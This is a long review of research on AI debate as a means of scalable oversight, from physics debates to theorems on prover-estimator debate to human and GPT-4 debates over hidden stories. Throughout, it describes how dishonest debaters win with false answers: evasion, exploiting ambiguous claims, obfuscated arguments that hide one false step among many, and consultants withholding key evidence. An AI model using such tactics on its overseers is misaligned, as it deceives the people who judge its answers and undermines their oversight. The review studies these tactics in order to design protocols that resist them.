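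The search was limited to 1,296 evaluations, which covered 2.2% of the possible sets of cells for consultancy, but only 0.37% of the outcomes of a two-turn debate and 0.09% of the paths through a four-turn debate. With equal budgets, the debaters were therefore further from optimal play than the consultant. The experimenters had no clear explanation for why four-turn debate did so much worse than two-turn debate with trained judges. The limited search may be part of the reason, since the two were within half a point of each other under exact search. If so, the debaters were least like the theorem's perfect players in the runs that bear most directly on the theorem.

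The judge networks were also small, and larger ones might learn to exploit the structure of a debate in ways these could not. There is some evidence that even the small judges could use this structure. When the judge saw only the cells and the critic named no class, knowing who had picked each cell improved its results on MNIST by 5 points in two-turn debate and by 11 or 12 in four-turn debate. But the experimenters pointed out that the judge may just have been using this information to work out which digit the proposer had named.

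Finally, the agents in these games don't argue. As a minimal substitute, the experimenters let them attach a one-bit symbol to each cell, which the judge could learn to interpret. This changed accuracy by at most about one point, and the agents seem to have used the symbols mainly to repeat the proposer's answer, which the judge could already see. Four bits with no prior meaning convey much less than a sentence such as "if it were grass, there would be green at the top", so this result is weak evidence about debate in language.

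The experimenters pointed out that a judge with unlimited computing power and only four cells to look at would not need arguments, because it could work out everything the cells imply. Arguments help a judge that has the evidence but not the time to think it through. The judge in the image games is in nearly the opposite position, because most of the picture is hidden and a small network can process the visible part in a fraction of a second.

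## Human debates about physics and the problem of obfuscated arguments

The 2018 argument concerns a judge who can see the whole problem but can't work through it. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI put human judges in roughly this position. Two people argued about a physics puzzle in front of a judge who could read the full question but didn't know enough physics to answer it. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, early 2020) describes these debates and the rules the team developed for them. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reports a way of winning with false answers that none of the team's rules had stopped.

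### Physics puzzles with nothing hidden

Many of the puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the cube melts. It stays the same, because the floating cube displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

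The researchers had also tried hiding a text from the judge and letting the debaters quote from it, as several later studies do. They preferred physics partly because its concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to the judges, which seemed like a difficulty debate would have to overcome. They avoided questions like one about slinkies, where videos showed what happens but nobody on the team could explain why. A debater whose only reason is having seen the result has no argument that the debate can break down into smaller claims.

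The first judges were crowd workers. The team planned to compare their accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before any help and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers rushed, but debates also failed too often when the judges were intelligent, motivated and willing to spend about an hour. The team therefore stopped looking for a statistical improvement over a baseline and looked for rules that would give honest debaters a clear, systematic advantage. Whenever a dishonest debater found a reliable way to win, the researchers changed the rules and tried again.

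This was a quick way to find weaknesses, but neither post gives the number of debates or the judges' accuracy, and most of the testing took place within the team. The posts are therefore weak evidence that debate works under any particular rules, but better evidence of how it fails, because one repeatable strategy for winning with a false answer is enough to show a problem.

### Making the dishonest debater commit

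In the early debates, people could write whatever they liked, and the dishonest debater often won by evasion. In one exchange about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The opponent pretended not to understand the question and asked a different one. Judges lost track of which objections still stood. A dishonest debater could also set up the problem in a misleading way at the start and then make only true statements within that setup.

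The team replaced free text with a recursive format, in which each round zooms in on one part of the round before.

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four claims, and together with the position it supports it may not exceed 250 characters.
2. Each debater lists objections to the other's argument.
3. Each debater either concedes an objection or challenges it.
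4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When nobody challenges an objection, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins that round wins the debate.

This has the same structure as the prime-counting game, but uses ordinary language instead of numbers. To make the test hard for the honest side, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue in step 4. The team told the judge to assume that one of the two debaters never lies. The judge could then accept any claim both debaters agreed on, and decide the debate on a single proven lie without weighing two long arguments against each other.

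The new format exposed a problem with ambiguity. A physical quantity is hard to define in 250 characters, so even honest debaters wrote vague claims. In the iceberg puzzle, a dishonest debater argued that when the trapped air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean only the ice, whose displacement does increase, but without making the water spill. It could also mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement would make the water spill if it increased, but it doesn't. The dishonest debater could wait to see which half of the argument the opponent attacked, then choose the meaning that made that half correct.

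The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before either side knew which claim would be attacked. The judge sees the answer only if the debater quotes it. Barnes and colleagues illustrated this with primes again. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The true total is four, but the debater counts 5 twice. Cross-examination forces the debater to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it doesn't, the second count is false, and if it does, the ranges overlap and adding the two counts doesn't give the true total.

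People, unlike language models, cannot be copied, so the human debaters agreed to go back and replay part of a debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. The team also designed a version for pairs, in which a partner who has seen only the earlier rounds answers the question.

In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. However, Barnes and colleagues suspected that the resulting game has no equilibrium, because each debater has to be consistent with its own copies but unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. If they were right, this is a serious concern for debate, which relies on training to reach an equilibrium.

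By December 2020, the team had found several more ways to win dishonestly and had written a rule against each.

| What a dishonest debater could do | Rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Make only true claims that are misleading together | Either side may move the debate to the question of which answer the claims support |
| Return to the same question again and again, so that the debate never reaches a claim the judge can check | Choosing where to zoom in costs a debater a small part of their score |
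| Claim to be 99.99% sure when 98% is the right figure, and so look better 98% of the time | The score depends on the stated probabilities, not on who looked better |
| Say that A and B together refute the honest answer, when the honest debater knows only that A and B cannot both be true | Each probability takes the opponent's earlier answers as given |

The scoring rule in the third row heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Under a logarithmic rule, the overconfident debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one when the claim is true, and about 5.3 points less when it is false. Over many claims, the honest debater scores higher.

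### One false step in a hundred

None of these rules helps when the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw is. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater, supports a false answer with a 100-step argument. The answer follows only if every step is true, and exactly one is false. Bob, the honest debater, knows from other reasoning that the answer is wrong, so he knows that one of the steps is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which.

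Under the recursive rules, Bob has to object to a particular step. He can only guess, so there is a 99% chance that he picks a true one. The debate then focuses on that step, the judge finds nothing wrong, and Alice wins. Bob could instead tell the judge that he knows there is a false step somewhere but can't identify it. But a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about an honest argument of 100 true steps. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater defends and the other disputes, and a sample step that looks fine.

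Checking steps at random would not save much work. To have a 95% chance of finding the one false step, the judge would have to check 95 of the 100. If the conclusion could fail only when at least ten steps were false, 25 checks would give the same chance. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument in a debate only if it is short enough, or robust enough, for a random search to find a flaw.

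Letting the debaters state probabilities doesn't help Bob either. He would give each step a 99% chance of being true where Alice says 100%, and the judge would have to tell the two apart. Barnes and Christiano found much the same when they mapped out honest arguments about physics. Two of these arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half filled in, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was roughly 100% against 96%.

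Arguments of this kind are easy to produce. To defend a false statement F, Alice can pick any statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claim that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of those claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can split each claim with a new fifty-fifty statement, and after seven rounds of splitting she has 128 claims, of which 127 are true. In a physics debate, she would look for a statement that ought to be true if her answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong.

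Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Without friction, the pipes had to squirt equally far, or else someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, by which faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, seemed to show that one would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. By the end of 2020, the researchers thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

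The theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 avoids this difficulty because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Such a Bob would check every step, whether there were 100 or 100 trillion, and point to the false one. A real debater can be certain that a flaw exists and still be unable to locate it. Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a very large number known to have prime factors that nobody has found. Alice claims that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but a Bob who could reliably tell which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work in practice, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that involve searching for factors. They were more worried about cases in which honest and dishonest arguments look alike.

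They also described the loss in terms of complexity classes. If the debaters have only polynomial time, people can essentially trust only conclusions in MA. A "yes" answer to a problem in this class has a proof short enough to write out in full, and a checker can verify it quickly with a small chance of error. The 2018 proposal was attractive largely because a short debate could stand in for an exponentially large tree of arguments, and that advantage disappears. An expert can often be 90% sure of an answer, with good reason, without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

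How common the problem would be in practice is uncertain. According to a reply in the comments on the December post, the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments. In free-text debates, dishonest debaters had so many other tricks that it was unclear how much obfuscation added. Still, the evidence that the problem can occur is strong, because the logical recipe works for any false claim and no rule in the recursive format counters it.

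### Writing out every step

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater never has to find a flaw in an argument too big to read. Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob reads all of it and names one step, and the judge checks only that step. In the 100-step example, Bob can find the false step without guessing because every step is simple enough for him to assess.

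In the formal model, human judgement is an oracle, a black box that answers any question. The debaters know enough about people to predict its answers. In the simplest version, where the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debater's work on an argument of T steps grows only slightly faster than T. Actual people have to answer the same number of questions however large T is.

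People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analysed an oracle that answers with fixed probabilities. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because it is badly flawed, and predicts that 75% of human raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters look at that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

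This version needs an extra assumption, because tiny errors in thousands of probabilities could add up to a wrong result. The computation must be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if every probability in the oracle shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K times δ. The number of human judgements then depends on K² and not on the length of the argument, but it can still be enormous. For K = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error as small as 1 in 600. These numbers were presumably chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer judgements.

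A more basic limit is that the theorems only cover arguments that a person with enough patience could check from beginning to end. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains why this may not be enough. Even if an AI system's own computation is short, the version that people can judge may be far too long for the system to write out. The debaters would then have to go back to focusing on parts of an argument that nobody has written down, and the problem of obfuscation would return.

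The model also relies heavily on human judgement. It allows for disagreement between people but not for people being consistently wrong about some questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that case unresolved. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that later theoretical work has shown that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

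### Putting probabilities on the steps

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the zooming in but changes Bob's task. Alice, now the prover, answers the question and breaks her answer into a few subclaims. Bob, now the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others, but never has to say which one is false. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine next, and at each level she says whether Bob's probability for the claim in dispute is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

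Alice earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she names the wrong direction. In the last round, the error is the difference between Bob's probability and the human verdict. In earlier rounds, it is the inconsistency between his probability for a claim and his probabilities for its parts. Alice also gets an initial reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

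Bob can defeat the 100-step argument without knowing where the flaw is. He says that each step is 99% likely to be true but that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. To gain points, Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. If she picks a step at random and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 points in each of the 99 cases where the step is true and loses 0.99 points in the one case where it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

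But a dishonest Bob can say the same about an honest argument. If all 100 steps are true, each of his probabilities is off by only 0.01, yet together they make a true conclusion look false. An honest Alice would gain very little by exposing him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ times ε. A chain of 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, which is very unstable. In their contrasting example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is only 4.

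The main theorem shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator if she can answer every subclaim and has a stable way to break down the problem. It also shows that for any dishonest prover, some estimator with not much more computing power than hers can prevent her from gaining much by lying, even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable. The protocol is therefore more likely to reject a true answer than to reward a false one. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for her answer, but in some subjects there may not be one. The method suits conclusions that draw on many partly independent pieces of evidence much better than deductive proofs, which usually fail if any step fails.

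The theorem has been corrected once. The original version defined stability using conditional probabilities, and three researchers who are now co-authors found that this made the main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

The corrected guarantees also require a lot of computation. Bob must track every combination of true and false subclaims, and the bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, or about a billion for ten, so each claim can have only a few subclaims. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff also shrinks with each level of zooming in. For an argument with ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096 of a point, a difference that noise in training might easily hide.

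### How much the judge has to read

The 2026 work on debate query complexity measures the judge's effort, not the debaters' ability, by counting the bits of a debate and its input that the judge must inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that their logarithmic bound on this number is close to the best possible. A judge who reads ℓ bits one at a time, using each to decide where to look next, can reach at most about 2^ℓ different places across all the values those bits could take. If the right answer can depend on any of n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so ℓ must be at least about log₂ n, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge choose at random where to look would reduce ℓ by at most a few bits.

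This result doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, because it again assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob needs only seven bits to name one step out of 100, and the judge could check that step at once, but a Bob with limited computing power doesn't know which step to name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed debaters with limited computing power among their open problems, along with whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts.

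In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) proposed replacing the two debaters with a single prover. They objected that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. In the 2018 proposal, training is supposed to produce truthfulness, so this objection is a doubt about whether the training would work. Their method applies to robust computations, in which the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgements change. The judge can then check only a sample of the judgements. In the version that needs the fewest checks, the sample size is proportional to 1/ε, regardless of how many judgements the computation contains. No such method can work for every computation, because if the result depends on every judgement, the judge has to check them all.

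The condition is similar to ρ-stability, and to the robust arguments that Barnes and Christiano thought a random search could handle. If an argument has enough redundancy to survive obfuscation, sampling may be enough to verify it, which makes it less clear what an opponent contributes. But the single-prover method also requires an exact description of the computation as a circuit. That would be hard to write for an argument in ordinary language, so debate may still be more useful for such arguments.

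### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model. The prover claimed that an answer was correct and broke the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gave probabilities. Larger commercial models judged the final claims in place of a person. For up to 100 rounds, Guan and Hou trained the estimator with the aim of matching its probabilities to the judges' verdicts. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it partly for finding the estimator's errors.

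Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a run with a three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it had access to the story. A four-day run with an eight-billion-parameter model went no better.

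Guan and Hou described the outcome as degenerate strategies and blamed a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training by gradient descent can learn. Their measurements fit a simpler explanation, that the one-billion-parameter prover probably learned no strategy at all, since it hardly changed during training. Models this small may be unable to break down a question about a long story, in which case the incentives could not have worked. The experiment does show that the protocol is hard to get running, which is consistent with the theorem. But it is very weak evidence about whether the protocol prevents obfuscation, because Guan and Hou used shallow debates, planted no hidden flaws and did not measure how often obfuscated arguments appeared.

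## Human debates on reading comprehension

OpenAI's researchers found several ways debate can fail in the physics debates, but they got no accuracy figures. A group at New York University later obtained such figures with a task that was easier to score. People debated questions about short stories that the judge had not read, or had no time to read properly. Reading a story takes only about half an hour, so experimenters can recreate this information gap for every new question. They also know the right answers in advance.

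### Questions that skimming cannot answer

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset made to test how well language models understand long texts. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them old science fiction stories. The question writers read each text in full and earned bonuses for questions that were hard but had one clear answer.

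Five people then tried each question with 45 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and three to five others answered it after reading the whole text without a time limit. Questions that most of the hurried group got wrong make up the hard subset, which is half of the dataset. New readers with unlimited time agreed on the right answer to 89.1% of these hard questions. The answers are therefore in the texts, but finding them usually takes more than a quick search.

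That makes QuALITY a reasonable stand-in for work that a supervisor could check in principle but doesn't have time to. Bowman (2022), in *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, described the group's goal as getting people to answer such questions reliably without anyone spending the twenty minutes or so it takes to read the text. Language models of the time handled long texts poorly (the best one Pang and colleagues tested scored 55.4%), so the group hired people to write the arguments.

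### Written arguments and a time limit

In the first experiment, each side made one argument and nobody replied. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reported it in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. They produced 2,944 arguments, half of them for wrong answers.

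The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to choose between two answers and could look through the whole story in that time. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotations that both writers had picked, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had misled most hurried readers, and most careful readers had rated it the most tempting wrong answer. On these questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions, so the quotations helped a little and the arguments added nothing.

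One possible reason was that neither argument included a rebuttal of the other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had ten writers add a counter-argument to each original argument. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 after a trial round, and allowed five minutes per judgement. Judges could abstain, and could expect to earn more by doing so if they were less than 60% sure under the first payment scheme, or less than 75% sure under the second. The table gives the judges' decisions after the second turn.

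| What the judge saw besides the story | Abstaining pays below | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations, arguments and counter-arguments | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

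### Possible reasons for the null results

Poor writing is an unlikely explanation. Parrish and colleagues read four of the stories and graded the arguments about them out of ten. Both sides averaged above seven, and most counter-arguments answered the argument they were aimed at. Lack of time doesn't explain much either, because in the first study's pilot, accuracy was almost the same for judges given 60 seconds and judges given 120.

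Distrust may have played a part. In a survey after the first study, about a quarter of the workers said they had come to ignore the arguments, some after being misled. Ignoring the arguments is sensible when half of them defend a wrong answer, but it also meant that these workers missed the good ones. Some questions also suited debate poorly. On matters of interpretation, such as a story's mood, both answers could be partly right, and the two sides' arguments were about equally convincing.

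The baseline probably matters more, because judges without arguments could still search the story and see the quotations that both advocates had chosen. Both experiments therefore tested whether an advocate's arguments help a judge who already has the advocate's evidence. They provide little evidence about a judge who depends on the debaters for everything.

Bowman considered the first result only very slight evidence against debate. In the comments on that post, Paul Christiano said he strongly suspected that debates with more turns could handle these questions, and that if they couldn't, it would be significant evidence about debate or about human reasoning. The two-turn experiment is weak evidence on whether longer debates would work, because its debates were still very short, with only one round of replies, and the judges could not ask questions.

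### Hiding the story and letting the judge ask questions

Michael and colleagues changed all of this in their 2023 study. The judge could not open the story at all, could question the debaters after every round, and decided when to end the debate. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student trained in Jewish legal argument.

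The researchers used only hard questions about science fiction stories and dropped any that a reader could answer from a sentence or two of the text.

1. The judge reads the question and two answers, one of them right, and states a probability for each.
2. Two debaters, each assigned an answer, write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge updates the probabilities, comments and asks questions.
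4. The debaters reply in turn, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge ends the debate.

A debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story. Anything else the debater wrote could be false. The software highlighted the quotations in yellow and showed their position in the story, so the judge knew they were genuine and in what order they appeared.

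Judges scored the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before the deduction, a judge who put 90% on the right answer scored about −0.15, one who stayed at 50% scored −1, and one who put 1% on it scored about −6.6. The rule rewards judges for reporting their true confidence, and the deduction discourages them from prolonging the debate until they have read most of the story. Debaters scored the logarithm of the judge's probability for their own answer, with no deduction for length.

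The researchers devised consultancy, in which a single consultant argued without an opponent, as a comparison to isolate the opponent's effect. The consultant had 1,500 characters per round, including 500 for quotations, and the judge could keep asking questions for as long as it seemed worthwhile.

### One question as a debate and as a consultancy

Michael and colleagues published transcripts from every condition for one question, which they picked because it shows the differences between conditions well. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the comic spy story "The Cool War", sells ammunition to two Cubans in Stockholm. The right answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans.

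The honest debater opened with a passage in which the Cubans have been arrested and complain that a "fat little Russian" framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." This sounds like a direct statement of motive, and the judge moved from 50% to 70% for the wrong answer. The judge asked the honest debater to show that the fat little Russian was Pashkov, and the dishonest debater to provide the full scene of the sale.

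In the second round, the honest debater quoted Pashkov giving his size for a hospital gown as "short and fat". The dishonest debater quoted more of the friendly talk between Pashkov and the Cubans. The judge now gave the right answer a 60% chance and wanted to know how the framing had worked.

In the third round, the honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and a later one in which a guard reports finding both. The dishonest debater finally supplied part of the scene the judge had been asking for, including the moment when Pashkov slips the invoice into his pocket. The judge ended the debate with 99% confidence in the right answer, noting that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the dishonest debater had not contested it.

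In the consultancy, the consultant was assigned the wrong answer and defended it for eleven turns. The judge asked what someone arguing for the other answer would cite. The consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested but never mentioned that Pashkov had left their invoice in a stolen car. The judge even asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story. The judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something but could not find out what, and finally put 60% on the wrong answer.

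Persistent questioning sometimes worked. In another published consultancy, about a story in which people have their bodies altered to live on other planets, the judge kept asking for the text between the consultant's quotations. After many requests, the consultant quoted the words "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", which badly damaged the case for the assigned answer. The judge chose the right answer after nine turns, but the researchers called this outcome unusual.

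### Accuracy, confidence and length

Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies, all with human judges. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, replaced the human debaters or consultant in 163 of them. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between judges' confidence and their accuracy.

| Condition | Number | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error | Average judge score |
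|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate led by ten percentage points. The researchers estimated that even a perfect process would reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were faulty or arguable. In one debate about the specialties of two doctors, both answers were clearly wrong according to the story, and the debaters argued partly about what the question writer must have been thinking.

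Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies, and judges saw 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Human debate was the only condition in which judges scored better on average than they would have by answering "50%" at the start and stopping. In the other three conditions, the penalties for extra rounds and confident mistakes outweighed the benefit of what judges learned.

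Judges were still overconfident when they were most certain. When they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, they were right 88% of the time. This matters if a developer plans to act only on confident verdicts.

The evidence for debate's lead over consultancy is moderate. A difference this large would arise by chance 4% of the time, or just under 5% after allowing for differences between judges. The researchers did not assign sessions to conditions at random. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and only devised consultancy in June, so participants had more practice at debates, and the mix of participants changed over time. Some stories and questions were also repeated, though the researchers checked and found no sign that this had distorted the result.

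### Why judges got answers wrong

The researchers read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per case. The table shows the most informative causes. Judging from the percentages, there were about 24 such debates and 25 such consultancies, so one case changes a figure by about four points.

| Cause of the error | Debates | Consultancies |
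|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

Most of the mistakes in debates look avoidable. A rule against stopping after one round would have prevented some of them, and a better honest debater would have prevented others. The main problem in consultancy is harder to fix because the judge has to guess what the consultant is leaving out. More skilled consultants would presumably make their omissions harder to notice. Michael and colleagues therefore expected debate to improve as experts become more capable, and consultancy to get worse. They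 acknowledged that dishonest debaters would improve too, so the prediction about debate is uncertain.

### GPT-4 as the debater

With GPT-4 in the expert's role, debate did no better than consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference well within chance. In debates, the model used only about a quarter of its quotation allowance, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. In its debate about "The Cool War", both sides kept returning to the line about disturbances near the United States. The side defending the wrong answer also quoted the report about the stolen car and the invoice, which helped its opponent. After seven rounds the judge called the debate "circular" and ended it with 65% confidence in the right answer.

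GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. They could often catch it in a clumsy lie or get it to make a good case for the other answer. Adding an opponent helps little when the judge can already detect the expert's dishonesty.

Michael and colleagues present the four results as a trend. Accuracy was higher with skilled people than with GPT-4 in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). This fits their prediction, but two points are weak evidence of a trend, and neither difference was statistically significant. People and GPT-4 also differ in more than skill. OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful and honest, which may have made it worse at lying in particular. Later studies, including *Debating with More Persuasive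 LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the trend with language models of varying persuasiveness, again using stories hidden from the judge.

### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Debate's ten-point lead over consultancy depends heavily on how often consultants had to defend a wrong answer. Dishonest human consultants convinced the judge 40% of the time. If about half of the consultants were dishonest, consultancy's overall accuracy of 74% means that honest ones convinced the judge about 88% of the time. Most of consultancy's errors therefore came from cases in which the experimenters had assigned the consultant a wrong answer. If consultants had defended the right answer nine times out of ten, and judges had reacted the same way, accuracy would have been about 85%, level with debate.

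Michael and colleagues had a good reason for the even split. It starts both formats from the same 50% chance, so any improvement comes from what the judge learns in the exchange and not from the expert's track record. They also noted that a model trained on human feedback may be right more than half the time. The design can therefore measure how well an opponent protects the judge against a determined liar, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a developer would gain by replacing a single adviser with a debate. For this reason, some later experiments use open consultancy as a stronger baseline.

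The same figures allow a rough comparison of incentives, which is closer to what the 2018 proposal was about. Consultants persuaded the judge about 88% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 40% when arguing for the wrong one. Debaters did so 84% and 16% of the time. Arguing for the right answer therefore raised the success rate by 68 points in debate and about 48 in consultancy. This favours debate, though by less than it may seem, because experts who could choose their side would presumably lie only on questions where they expected to succeed, and an experiment with assigned sides cannot show how often that would be.

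It is also unclear which part of debate helps. In debate the judge hears both sides, and each side can rebut the other, whereas consultancy offers neither. The 2023 study did not test judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments, although judges had done best in that condition in the single-turn experiment. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) later separated the two effects using language models. Showing the judge two independent one-sided cases, with no rebuttals, closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate. Much of the benefit in the human study may likewise have come from giving someone a reason to look for evidence on the other side.

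### Beyond short stories and human skill

The study gives fairly good evidence that opposing debaters can quickly find the decisive passages in a text the judge cannot see. Stories suit this process unusually well because a few verified lines often settle the question, and the judge can understand them as soon as a debater reveals them. This is probably why Michael and colleagues had little trouble with obfuscated arguments.

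Even fiction raises questions that don't work this way. Beth Barnes, who had led the physics debates, reported in a comment on Bowman's post that the earlier team had also tried long stories and did not expect debate to work reliably on them. The debaters often had a view on whether a text implied something but didn't know which words had given them that view, so they couldn't point to those words. Other answers rested on many quotations that were each weak evidence, and the honest debater had to judge how strong they were together. Michael and colleagues raised a similar worry about expert intuition and about patterns learned from thousands of examples.

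In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of research, a team member named the single subject area as a caveat. The human study also involved no training, so it measured only judge accuracy. There was no gap in reasoning ability between debaters and judges, since the same people served in both roles and differed only in who had read the story.

The debaters were good, but not close to optimal. Honest debaters overlooked important evidence in nearly half of the debates they should have won, and one lied about the story, was caught by the opponent and lost. Dishonest debaters presumably missed opportunities too, but these are harder to spot afterwards, because a reader would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. Michael and colleagues conceded that some strategy their participants hadn't found might reliably defeat honest debaters. Their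 pilots and data collection had already taken nearly a year, and they thought a thorough search for such strategies might only become practical with AI debaters.

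## Language-model debaters, hidden texts and the effect of persuasiveness

Michael and colleagues could not properly test their prediction that more skilled experts would help debate and hurt consultancy, because experimenters cannot adjust a person's persuasiveness. They can adjust a language model's, and from 2023 experimenters ran debates between models about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Those models are long out of date, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. How judge accuracy changes with the debaters' skill still matters, because developers would need debate most when models are far more skilled than their judges.

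### Checked quotations

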